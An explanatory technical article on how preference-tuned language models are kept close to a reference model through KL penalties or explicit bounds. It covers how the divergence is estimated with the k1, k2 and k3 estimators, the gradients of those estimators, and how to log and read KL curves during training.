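# Limiting KL divergence from a reference model in preference-tuned language models: penalties, explicit bounds and how they are set

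## What the reference model is and why a tuned model is kept close to it

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model can already write fluent text before this stage, and most methods limit how far tuning can move it from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a penalty on this divergence as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026, though some recipes for reasoning and tool-using models now leave it out.

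### From human judgements to a trained policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Because it chooses tokens one after another, it also defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution a policy, written π.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that hired labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which responses the labelers preferred. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns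 a single number r(x, y). The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the predicted log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second, so a response that scores one point higher has a predicted chance of about 73 percent of being preferred.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The SFT model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raised the probability of responses that scored well. This step needs no human labeling, so it is cheap to run for a long time, but nobody corrects the reward model when it is wrong. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for diverging from the SFT model. In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3.

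Two copies of the SFT model are in memory during reinforcement learning. Training changes one, the policy π, and leaves the other, π_ref, frozen. The training code uses π_ref only to compute how probable each of the policy's responses would have been before reinforcement learning began.

The reference need not be an SFT model. Lambert notes that it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2. For most of their summarisation runs, the reference was the pretrained model with no supervised tuning for the task, but they first lowered its sampling temperature. This concentrated probability on the likelier tokens, so the reference distribution was somewhat sharper than the raw model's.

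### KL divergence between two language models

For a single prompt x, the divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) at x = Σ over all y of π(y | x) · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The term in brackets is the log-ratio of one response, which measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference, on a logarithmic scale. The sum averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Practitioners often say "KL distance", but Lambert points out that this is loose usage because KL divergence is not a true metric. For a whole training set, the KL divergence is also averaged over prompts, so an average of 10 nats could mean that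 half the prompts are at zero and the other half at 20.

No one can enumerate every possible response, so training code estimates the average from samples. The log-ratio of any one sample is easy to compute, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = Σ over tokens t of [log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)]

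Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1. The token log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, which add up to 1.39 nats. The whole response has probability 0.09 under the policy and 0.0225 under the reference, a ratio of four, whose logarithm is also 1.39. Many implementations use the sum directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

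Small changes in the probability of each token multiply into a large change over a whole continuation. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. At that divergence, the policy typically makes each token it samples about one and a half times as probable as the reference does, and the whole continuation roughly 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable.

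KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's responses, while the forward direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's. If the reference gives a nonsense string a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to one in ten while scaling everything else down evenly, the reverse KL is about 1.06 nats. The forward KL is only 0.11 nats, because the reference almost never produces the string. If training instead removes responses that make up half of the reference's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the reference still produces responses that the policy cannot.

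Reverse KL is therefore good at preventing text that the reference model would be unlikely to generate, but less effective at preventing a loss of variety. It is also convenient to estimate, because training already samples from the policy. In preference tuning, "KL" without a qualifier normally means reverse KL.

### What the reference term is for

Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on a modified reward:

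R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Averaged over the policy's responses, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. They gave three reasons for it.

The KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and reverse KL equals the policy's negative entropy plus the average of −log π_ref over its responses. Subtracting KL from the reward therefore favors both varied responses and text that is probable under the reference. A policy that always gives the same response y has a KL of −log π_ref(y), which is about 21 nats if the reference would write y once in a billion tries. A large enough reward can still outweigh the resulting penalty.

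The KL term also keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, in the simplest case all generated by the reference model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the same justification in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). To test the effect of weakening the limit, they trained summarisation policies with a range of values of β and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

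The last reason, which is specific to the task, is that the penalty can preserve qualities of a good response that the reward leaves out, as well as guard against errors in the reward. When Ziegler and colleagues wanted cheerful continuations of passages from books, they asked labelers to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The researchers also tuned a policy without the penalty. Instead of human labelers, this run used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. The tuned policy continued a passage about a lover, a quarrel over someone's clothes and a question about an exploded aircraft with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent probability that the text is positive.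 The researchers then tried an entropy bonus without any reference term. The words varied more but were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), so the part of the penalty that matters for coherence is the one that contains π_ref. These are only a few printed samples under a programmed reward, and they do not measure how often such a collapse occurs.

An accident in the same project showed that a model can stay fluent while being trained towards the wrong goal. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to produce low-rated text but was still pulled towards natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon produced only such text, in readable prose, whatever the prompt. A reference term keeps the policy's writing similar to the reference model's, but it doesn't ensure that the reward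 favors the right text.

The technique is older than RLHF on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. This penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory that trades reward against deviation from a prior policy. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 percent to almost nothing, and listeners rated the tuned melodies above those of the original network. For comparison, the researchers also tuned the network on the rules alone, and it lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs. Its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the fixed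 copy, which is what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. Ziegler and colleagues cite this work as the model for their own penalty.

### The reference limit and the trust region

A typical RLHF run also limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, and this limit is easy to confuse with the one on distance from the reference. In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses and the algorithm takes several optimisation steps on that batch. The batch reflects the policy as it stood when the round began, π_old, so it becomes a poor guide once π has moved far from π_old. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that unrestrained steps on one batch often lead to "destructively large policy updates".

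An earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), prevents this by requiring the average KL(π_old ‖ π) to stay below a small number δ in each update. PPO instead clips the ratio of a token's probability under π to its probability under π_old. Once the ratio has moved outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the reward favours, moving it further does not increase the training objective. A limit of this kind is called a trust region and is meant to keep individual updates sound.

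The trust region moves after each round, when the new policy becomes π_old and the clipping band is re-centred on it. π_ref stays fixed, so only the reference term acts on the policy's total drift across rounds. Even if clipping held the rise in each token's probability to exactly 20 percent per round, a token that began at 1 percent could reach 95 percent after 25 rounds. Clipping does not strictly enforce that limit, and *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that it puts no hard bound on the KL divergence of an update or on cumulative drift.

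Many objectives limit both the policy's step from the old policy and its distance from the reference model. *ETR* (2026) splits the objective of GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, into a clipped part for the first limit and a KL term for the second.

The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "trust-region problem" for a bound around the reference model. Schulman and colleagues use β for a penalty on distance from π_old and ε for the width of the clipping band, and neither symbol refers to a reference model. When a paper mentions a KL penalty, it is worth checking which model the divergence is measured against.

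The two limits can also conflict. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that a policy which must stay near both its starting point and its latest version has less room to change as those two move apart. They split the KL penalty between the reference and the latest policy, and compared the result with ordinary PPO on a helpfulness task. An automated judge preferred the modified policy's responses to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, against 81 percent for ordinary PPO. The result comes from one task and one judge, and part of the gain may come from a weaker pull towards the reference. But it suggests that the limits interact, so a developer who changes one may need to retune the other.

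### A price or a ceiling

There are two ways to write the limit on distance from the reference. A penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

An explicit bound leaves the reward alone and restricts which policies are acceptable:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, while the bound ε limits the divergence itself, in nats. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a variance of one over the reference model's responses, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. A divergence of 10 nats therefore subtracts one standard deviation of reward for news articles and 0.3 standard deviations for Reddit posts.

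A developer who fixes the penalty coefficient β finds out only from the run how far the policy moves from the reference model. Fixing the KL bound ε instead sets that distance in advance, and the training procedure then has to find the coefficient that holds the policy there. With a suitable coefficient, the penalised problem is the Lagrangian form of the bounded one, but that coefficient is hard to know beforehand because it depends on the scale of the reward and on how much reward each further nat of divergence will yield. The same difficulty arose in TRPO, which limits the divergence of each single update. According to Schulman and colleagues, the theory behind TRPO suggested a penalty, but the algorithm uses a hard constraint because no single β worked well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

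## Measuring the divergence during training

A penalty and a bound both depend on the KL divergence, which the training code can only estimate because there are too many possible responses to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ responses of exactly 24 tokens, and most responses are longer. Exact methods exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell do not expect one for neural networks (*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, 2025).

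### From sampled responses to a number

Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the usual procedure in a few lines of code. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and both the policy and the reference model compute the log-probability of each token in that response. The code adds up the token log-ratios over each response and averages the totals over many responses. The reference model needs only one pass over each finished response.

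The sum should cover only the tokens the policy generated. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the code pads the shorter ones with filler tokens and has to mask these out of the sum, as the sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. The sum should include the token that ends the response, because the policy also learns when to stop. If the policy stops with probability 0.5 at a point where the reference would stop with probability 0.05, that token adds 2.3 nats.

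### Three estimators: k1, k2 and k3

The plain log-ratio is not the only quantity that code can average. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas, all built on the ratio r = π_ref / π for a sampled token or response:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, so it is unbiased, but single values are often negative and largely cancel one another when the models are close. k2 is never negative and varies much less. It is biased, because its average is a slightly different divergence, one that agrees with KL to second order when the models are close.

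k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref / π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the added term averages to zero and k3 stays unbiased. Since log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is also never negative. The added term tends to be low when k1 is high, which removes much of the noise. Statisticians call a term with this job a control variate.

Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The true KL is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.6) = 0.0204 nats.

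| Estimator | Value for A (r = 0.8) | Value for B (r = 1.2) | Average | Biased? | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | +0.223 | −0.182 | 0.0204 | No | Yes |
| k2 | 0.0249 | 0.0166 | 0.0208 | Yes | No |
| k3 | 0.0231 | 0.0177 | 0.0204 | No | No |

A single k1 value is about ten times the size of the KL it estimates. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would take about 9,900 samples with k1 and two with k3.

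The advantage of k2 and k3 over k1 shrinks as the KL divergence grows. Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2 percent. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25 percent too high on average.

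k3 can also go badly wrong when the policy has almost stopped producing something that the reference writes often. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 0.1, training has cut this to one in a million, and the other responses have scaled up evenly. The true KL is 0.105 nats. Nearly every sample is one of the other responses, for which k1 is 0.105 and k3 is only 0.005. The one sample in a million that hits the suppressed response has a k3 of about 100,000, which brings the long-run average back to the right value. A batch of ordinary size will almost always give 0.005.

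Something similar happens when r is the ratio for a whole response. At a divergence of 10 nats, r is usually tiny, so k3 is usually about one nat lower than k1, and rare samples with an enormous r make up the difference in the average. Amini and colleagues measured the effect on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of responses and no separate reward model. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The true divergence was about 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

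Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r. Whatever the cause, a gap of 0.48 between k3 and k1 means that r averaged about 0.52 over the samples instead of 1. Logging the mean of r takes little compute, and a mean far from 1 suggests that k3 is unreliable.

Computing k3 for each token and summing the results greatly reduces this problem, because token ratios are much less extreme than their product. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes this sum as common practice, and it is still an unbiased estimate of the divergence for the whole response. The paper also shows that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can give a biased gradient when training code differentiates it.

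### Averaging over the whole next-token distribution

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to choose. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which Amini and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses all of them. It keeps the sampled response as context but replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

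Σ over positions t, Σ over vocabulary v of π(v | x, y before t) · [log π(v | x, y before t) − log π_ref(v | x, y before t)]

In the example with tokens A and B, this gives 0.0204 every time. In a longer response, some noise remains because the sampled tokens determine which contexts the code compares. The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem in statistics, which uses the fact that replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of the outcome, never increases its variance. The estimator is therefore at least as precise as k1. It is also unbiased, and it can't be negative because each position contributes a true KL.

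In the film-review experiment, Rao–Blackwellisation lowered the standard deviation of the KL estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The first reduction cuts the variance by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of responses would. Adding the r − 1 term to k1 with the best possible weight, instead of the weight of 1 that gives k3, left the standard deviation at 0.16. The gain from Rao–Blackwellisation is useful but modest, and it was measured on one small model and one task.

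Computing the KL divergence over the full vocabulary adds little arithmetic, since both models compute their next-token distributions anyway. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the code has to handle 100,000 pairs of probabilities at each position instead of one. Schulman says one reason to use sample-based estimators is that the code is simpler when it stores only the log probability of each sample.

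An approximation that takes less compute keeps the K most likely tokens separate and merges the rest into one category. Zhang (2026) proves in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that this falls short of the full KL by exactly the divergence inside the merged category. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, while the reference gives them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.09. The true KL is 0.176 nats, but merging the last two tokens gives a KL of zero.

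### Why logged figures may not be comparable

A reported KL of 10 nats means little unless we know how it was measured. The most common difference is whether KL is summed over each response or averaged per token. Suppose a batch contains a response of 20 tokens with a total log-ratio of 4 nats and another of 400 tokens with a total of 20 nats. The average sum is 12 nats per response. Dividing all 24 nats by all 420 tokens gives 0.057 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.2 and 0.05 nats per token, for a mean of 0.125. All three are reasonable summaries of the batch, but a KL target set for one can't be used with the others.

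Response length affects the summed divergence even when all measurements use the same unit. If responses grow from 200 to 2,000 tokens while the divergence stays at 0.01 nats per token, the sum rises from 2 to 20 nats. The mean per token does not change, although the distribution over whole responses has moved much further from the reference.

Most runs also cut responses off at a maximum length. The sum then measures the divergence of the text up to that point, which is never more than the divergence of the full response. Raising the maximum length can therefore raise the logged KL even if the policy has not changed.

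The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. A policy tuned to write positive reviews has to depart further from the reference model when a prompt begins with a complaint than when it begins with praise, so adding negative prompts would probably raise the average divergence. Using a fixed set of held-out prompts allows comparison across checkpoints and runs.

#### Temperature

A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the policy's distribution, which can by itself produce measured divergence. Suppose both models give two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the code applies a temperature of 0.5 only to the policy. The policy's probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, which gives a KL of 0.08 nats per token before any training, or 40 nats over 500 such tokens.

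Applying the same temperature to both models removes the artefact, but it measures the divergence between two sharpened distributions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with one at temperature 1. Sampling methods that discard improbable tokens also cause a problem for k3, because the policy can no longer produce some of the reference's tokens and r therefore averages less than 1.

#### Samples from another model

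All these formulas assume that the tokens were sampled from the policy whose probabilities the code is using, but in large runs they often were not. Zhang describes training systems for agents in which separate machines keep generating responses with the last checkpoint they received while the learner continues updating the model. Even with identical parameters, the generation software can give slightly different probabilities from the training software because their numerical precision and sampling settings can differ.

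Suppose that tokens A and B are old samples from an early checkpoint that still matched the reference, so A appears 40 percent of the time. The average of k1 is now −0.020, which is impossible for a KL because it can't be negative. The average of k3 is 0.0199, which looks plausible but is neither the reverse KL (0.0204) nor the forward KL (0.0201). The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that on tokens from another source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction. The discrepancy is tiny here because the models are close, and it can be much larger when they are not.

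Multiplying each sample by π / π_old, where π_old is the policy that wrote it, restores the correct average. For a long response this weight is a product of many token ratios, and Shah and colleagues note that its variance can be high. Amini and colleagues found another gap in open-source PPO libraries, which apply the weight but compute the log-ratio from π_old instead of π. The divergence splits into two parts:

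KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π_old − log π_ref] + KL(π ‖ π_old)

where E averages over responses from π. The libraries estimate only the first part, so they leave out how far the policy has moved since it wrote the batch.

Differences between the generating software and the training software can also add up. If the policy's log probabilities come from the former and the reference's from the latter, a consistent discrepancy of 0.002 nats per token becomes 4 nats over 2,000 tokens. Zhang's method records the checkpoint version and the probabilities the sampler actually used, including the effects of temperature, so a developer can measure the mismatch separately.

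A curve labelled "KL" may not measure divergence from the reference model. In the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the logged "approx_kl" compares the new policy with the old one, so it can stay close to zero throughout a run that ends far from the reference.

### What to log beside the mean

A low mean can hide extreme cases. If 99 responses have log-ratios of 2 nats and one has 200, the mean is just under 4. Logging the maximum per-response log-ratio would reveal the outlier, while the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles show how widespread high values are. The responses with the highest log-ratios are most worth reading.

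Breaking the divergence down by type of prompt is also useful, because the overall mean can hide a large rise in one type. If coding questions make up a tenth of the prompts and their divergence rises from 5 to 25 nats while the rest stay the same, the mean rises by only 2 nats. It also helps to plot response length and the share of responses that hit the length cap, because a rise in the sum per response is hard to interpret without them.

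Entropy helps to explain why the KL is rising, because reverse KL is the policy's average of −log π_ref minus the policy's entropy. If entropy is falling while the average stays level, the policy is concentrating on a narrower set of responses that are also likely under the reference. If the average is rising, the policy is moving towards text that is unlikely under the reference.

Logging both directions of KL also helps detect a loss of variety. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They resumed training from the run's best checkpoint with different values of β, using that checkpoint as the reference, and measured both divergences after 100 steps. A larger β reduced the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much less. A developer who logged only the reverse KL would have overestimated how well the policy still covered the reference's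 solutions.

Schulman gives an estimator of forward KL that uses the policy's own samples, r log r − (r − 1). For tokens A and B it averages 0.0201, the correct value. But it fails where forward KL matters most. When training has cut a response's probability from 0.1 to one in a million, the forward KL is 1.06 nats, yet almost every sample from the policy gives 0.005. It is safer to draw some responses from the reference model and score them under both models, since about one in ten would be the suppressed response. This requires generating extra responses, but a developer can do it on a small prompt set at each saved checkpoint.

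### Reading the curve

When the reference is the model that training started from, the KL should begin at zero and rise as the policy learns. Lambert shows a run he considers healthy, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. The run had no KL penalty (β was zero), so a curve that levels off is not evidence that a penalty is limiting the KL. One run also cannot establish a normal level for others, because the KL value depends so much on length and units.

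Lambert says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Measuring before the first update is a simple way to find bugs, since two identical models should give log-ratios of zero apart from small numerical differences. Several faults leave recognisable patterns:

| Pattern | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| KL is well above zero before the first update | Misaligned tokens, different prompt formatting, a temperature on one side only, or the wrong reference checkpoint | Score one response with two copies of the same weights |
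| The average of k1 stays below zero over many batches | The tokens came from a different policy | Compare the sampler's recorded probabilities with the trainer's |
| KL stays at exactly zero while the reward changes | The reference is updating along with the policy, or the code compares the policy with itself | Compare the reference's weights with the saved file |
| The sum per response rises but the mean per token does not | Longer responses | Plot length and the share of responses at the cap |
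| KL jumps in a single step | A new prompt mix, a new length cap, or a damaging update | Measure the checkpoints on either side with the same fixed prompts |

Runaway KL is hard to recognise because no particular number of nats defines it. The most worrying sign is KL that rises faster and faster on fixed prompts, both per token and per response, while each additional nat brings less improvement on held-out tests. If the policy has found a trick that works on only some prompts, the upper percentiles of KL may rise before the median does. Falling entropy and repetitive text would support the diagnosis.

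A high or rising training reward doesn't rule out runaway divergence. Ziegler and colleagues' policy earned a very high score for repeating nonsense, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments the training reward and response length rose steadily while accuracy on a separate mathematics competition fell. Some training systems use a controller to adjust β based on the measured KL, but the controller will also respond to faulty measurements. When the measured KL starts rising faster, the developer should first repeat the measurement on fixed prompts with fresh samples from the current policy, then read the responses with the highest log-ratios and compare held-out quality with that of an earlier checkpoint.

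## Writing the limit as a penalty

For a single prompt x, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Exactly one distribution over responses maximises J, and its formula, derived in a few lines of algebra, makes the effect of β much easier to predict. Training may not reach that distribution, because the code follows an estimated gradient of the KL term, and several common ways of coding the term give the wrong gradient.

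### The policy that maximises the objective

Leaving x out for brevity, we can write both parts of J as one sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the weights π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. Dividing each weight by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

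π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the weights with Z · π* leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximises the objective. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this identity to contrast reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL to its target. The divergence from π* is easy to confuse with the one in the penalty, which is measured from π_ref.

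Suppose the reference model assigns responses A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | ~0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

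Each increase of β in a response's reward multiplies its odds relative to another response by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.5, C's reward is 2 higher than A's, or four times β, so the odds of C relative to A rise by a factor of e⁴, from 1:6 under the reference model to about 9:1.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Doubling both the reward and β also leaves π* unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward is known. A response that the reference model can never produce has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

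Training can't compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. A network may also be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case training can at best minimise the divergence between the two.

### The reference as a prior and the reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. A larger β reduces the reward's influence, so the posterior stays closer to the prior. Since J is at most β log Z, training raises a lower bound on β log Z, which statisticians call variational inference.

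Korbak and colleagues arrived at this reading by asking what happens without the penalty. Maximising reward alone leads to a policy that produces only the highest-reward response. In the example, the optimal policy would always write C, even if C's reward were only 0.001 higher than B's. If several responses tied for the highest reward, the policy could spread its probability among them but would give none to the rest.

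This collapse would happen even if the search tried every response, so poor exploration is not the cause. It would also happen with a reward that matched human preferences perfectly, and Korbak and colleagues argue that even then we would not want a language model that could produce only one text. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

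Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution over outputs, though they concede there is a case for producing only the best one when a person asks for a translation. A full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. It also lets them use methods that compare many samples, which can do better than choosing the single most probable output, since that output is often poor.

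The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Suppose a developer wants a model that never swears but otherwise behaves as before. The target is the reference distribution with every response that contains a swear word removed and the rest scaled up. The developer can approximate this target by fine-tuning, or by drawing responses from the reference and discarding those that contain swearing. If 2 percent of the reference's responses contain swearing, the target is only 0.02 nats from the reference.

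Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that it degenerates without a KL term, whereas other methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. They also acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing settings such as β and does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

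However, the penalty does not guarantee variety. In the table, the optimum at β = 0.1 is almost as collapsed as the optimum with no penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the general point that the target distribution is itself concentrated when regularisation is weak or when correct answers all earn the same reward. Under the formula for π*, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference. If the reference writes one correct solution 20 percent of the time and another 0.2 percent of the time, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for every β.

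*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term, which the KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability under the policy. Training then favours outcomes in proportion to their reward, and β only sets how far the result shifts towards the reference. So Korbak and colleagues are right that a penalty changes the target from a single response to a distribution, but the diversity of that distribution depends on β, the rewards and the reference.

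### Two places for the penalty in code

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, use the vector s = ∇ log π(y | x), which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make response y more probable. The gradient of the average reward is E[r · s], where r is the reward for y, so the code samples responses, multiplies each one's s by its reward, and uses the average to update the parameters. The code treats the reward as a constant and does not differentiate it.

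PPO-style implementations subtract β times each token's log-ratio from the reward and treat the result like any other reward. GRPO-style implementations leave the reward unchanged, add β times a KL estimate, usually k3, to the loss, and differentiate that estimate directly.

Normalisation also affects the two placements differently. GRPO usually divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt, but leaves the KL term unchanged. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the reward grows tenfold relative to the penalty, so the effective β is a tenth of the value set. When the penalty is already inside the reward, normalisation rescales both together. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises combining the two before any normalisation.

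### What each estimator does to the gradient

The average of an estimator k depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy appears in the formula for k and also determines which responses the code samples. Its full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · s]

Putting k in the loss gives only E[∇k], because automatic differentiation doesn't account for how the parameters affect sampling. Putting k in the reward gives only E[k · s]. Doing both gives the full gradient on fresh samples, but typical code does only one.

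The true gradient of the reverse KL is the benchmark. Applying the rule to k1 = log(π/π_ref), whose derivative is s, gives

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[s] + E[log(π/π_ref) · s]

The first term is zero. Since s = ∇π/π, the average of s is Σ π · ∇π/π = ∇Σ π, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The second term is the gradient that comes from putting k1 in the reward, so the traditional PPO method gives the correct gradient.

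To differentiate the penalty when it is part of the loss, let ρ = π_ref/π, the ratio that all three estimators use. The derivative of log ρ is −s, and the derivative of ρ is −ρ · s.

- k1 = −log ρ has the derivative s, which averages to zero. The reference model has dropped out entirely, so the term adds noise and no restraint.
- k2 = ½(log ρ)² has the derivative −log ρ · s, which is log(π/π_ref) · s. Its average is the true reverse-KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.
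- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ has the derivative (1 − ρ) · s. Its average is −Σ π_ref · s, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived these results and described the k3 loss as a bug whose restraining effect is incidental. The effect comes entirely from the added term ρ − 1, which is there only to reduce noise. (They call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse KL, the opposite of the usual convention in preference tuning.)

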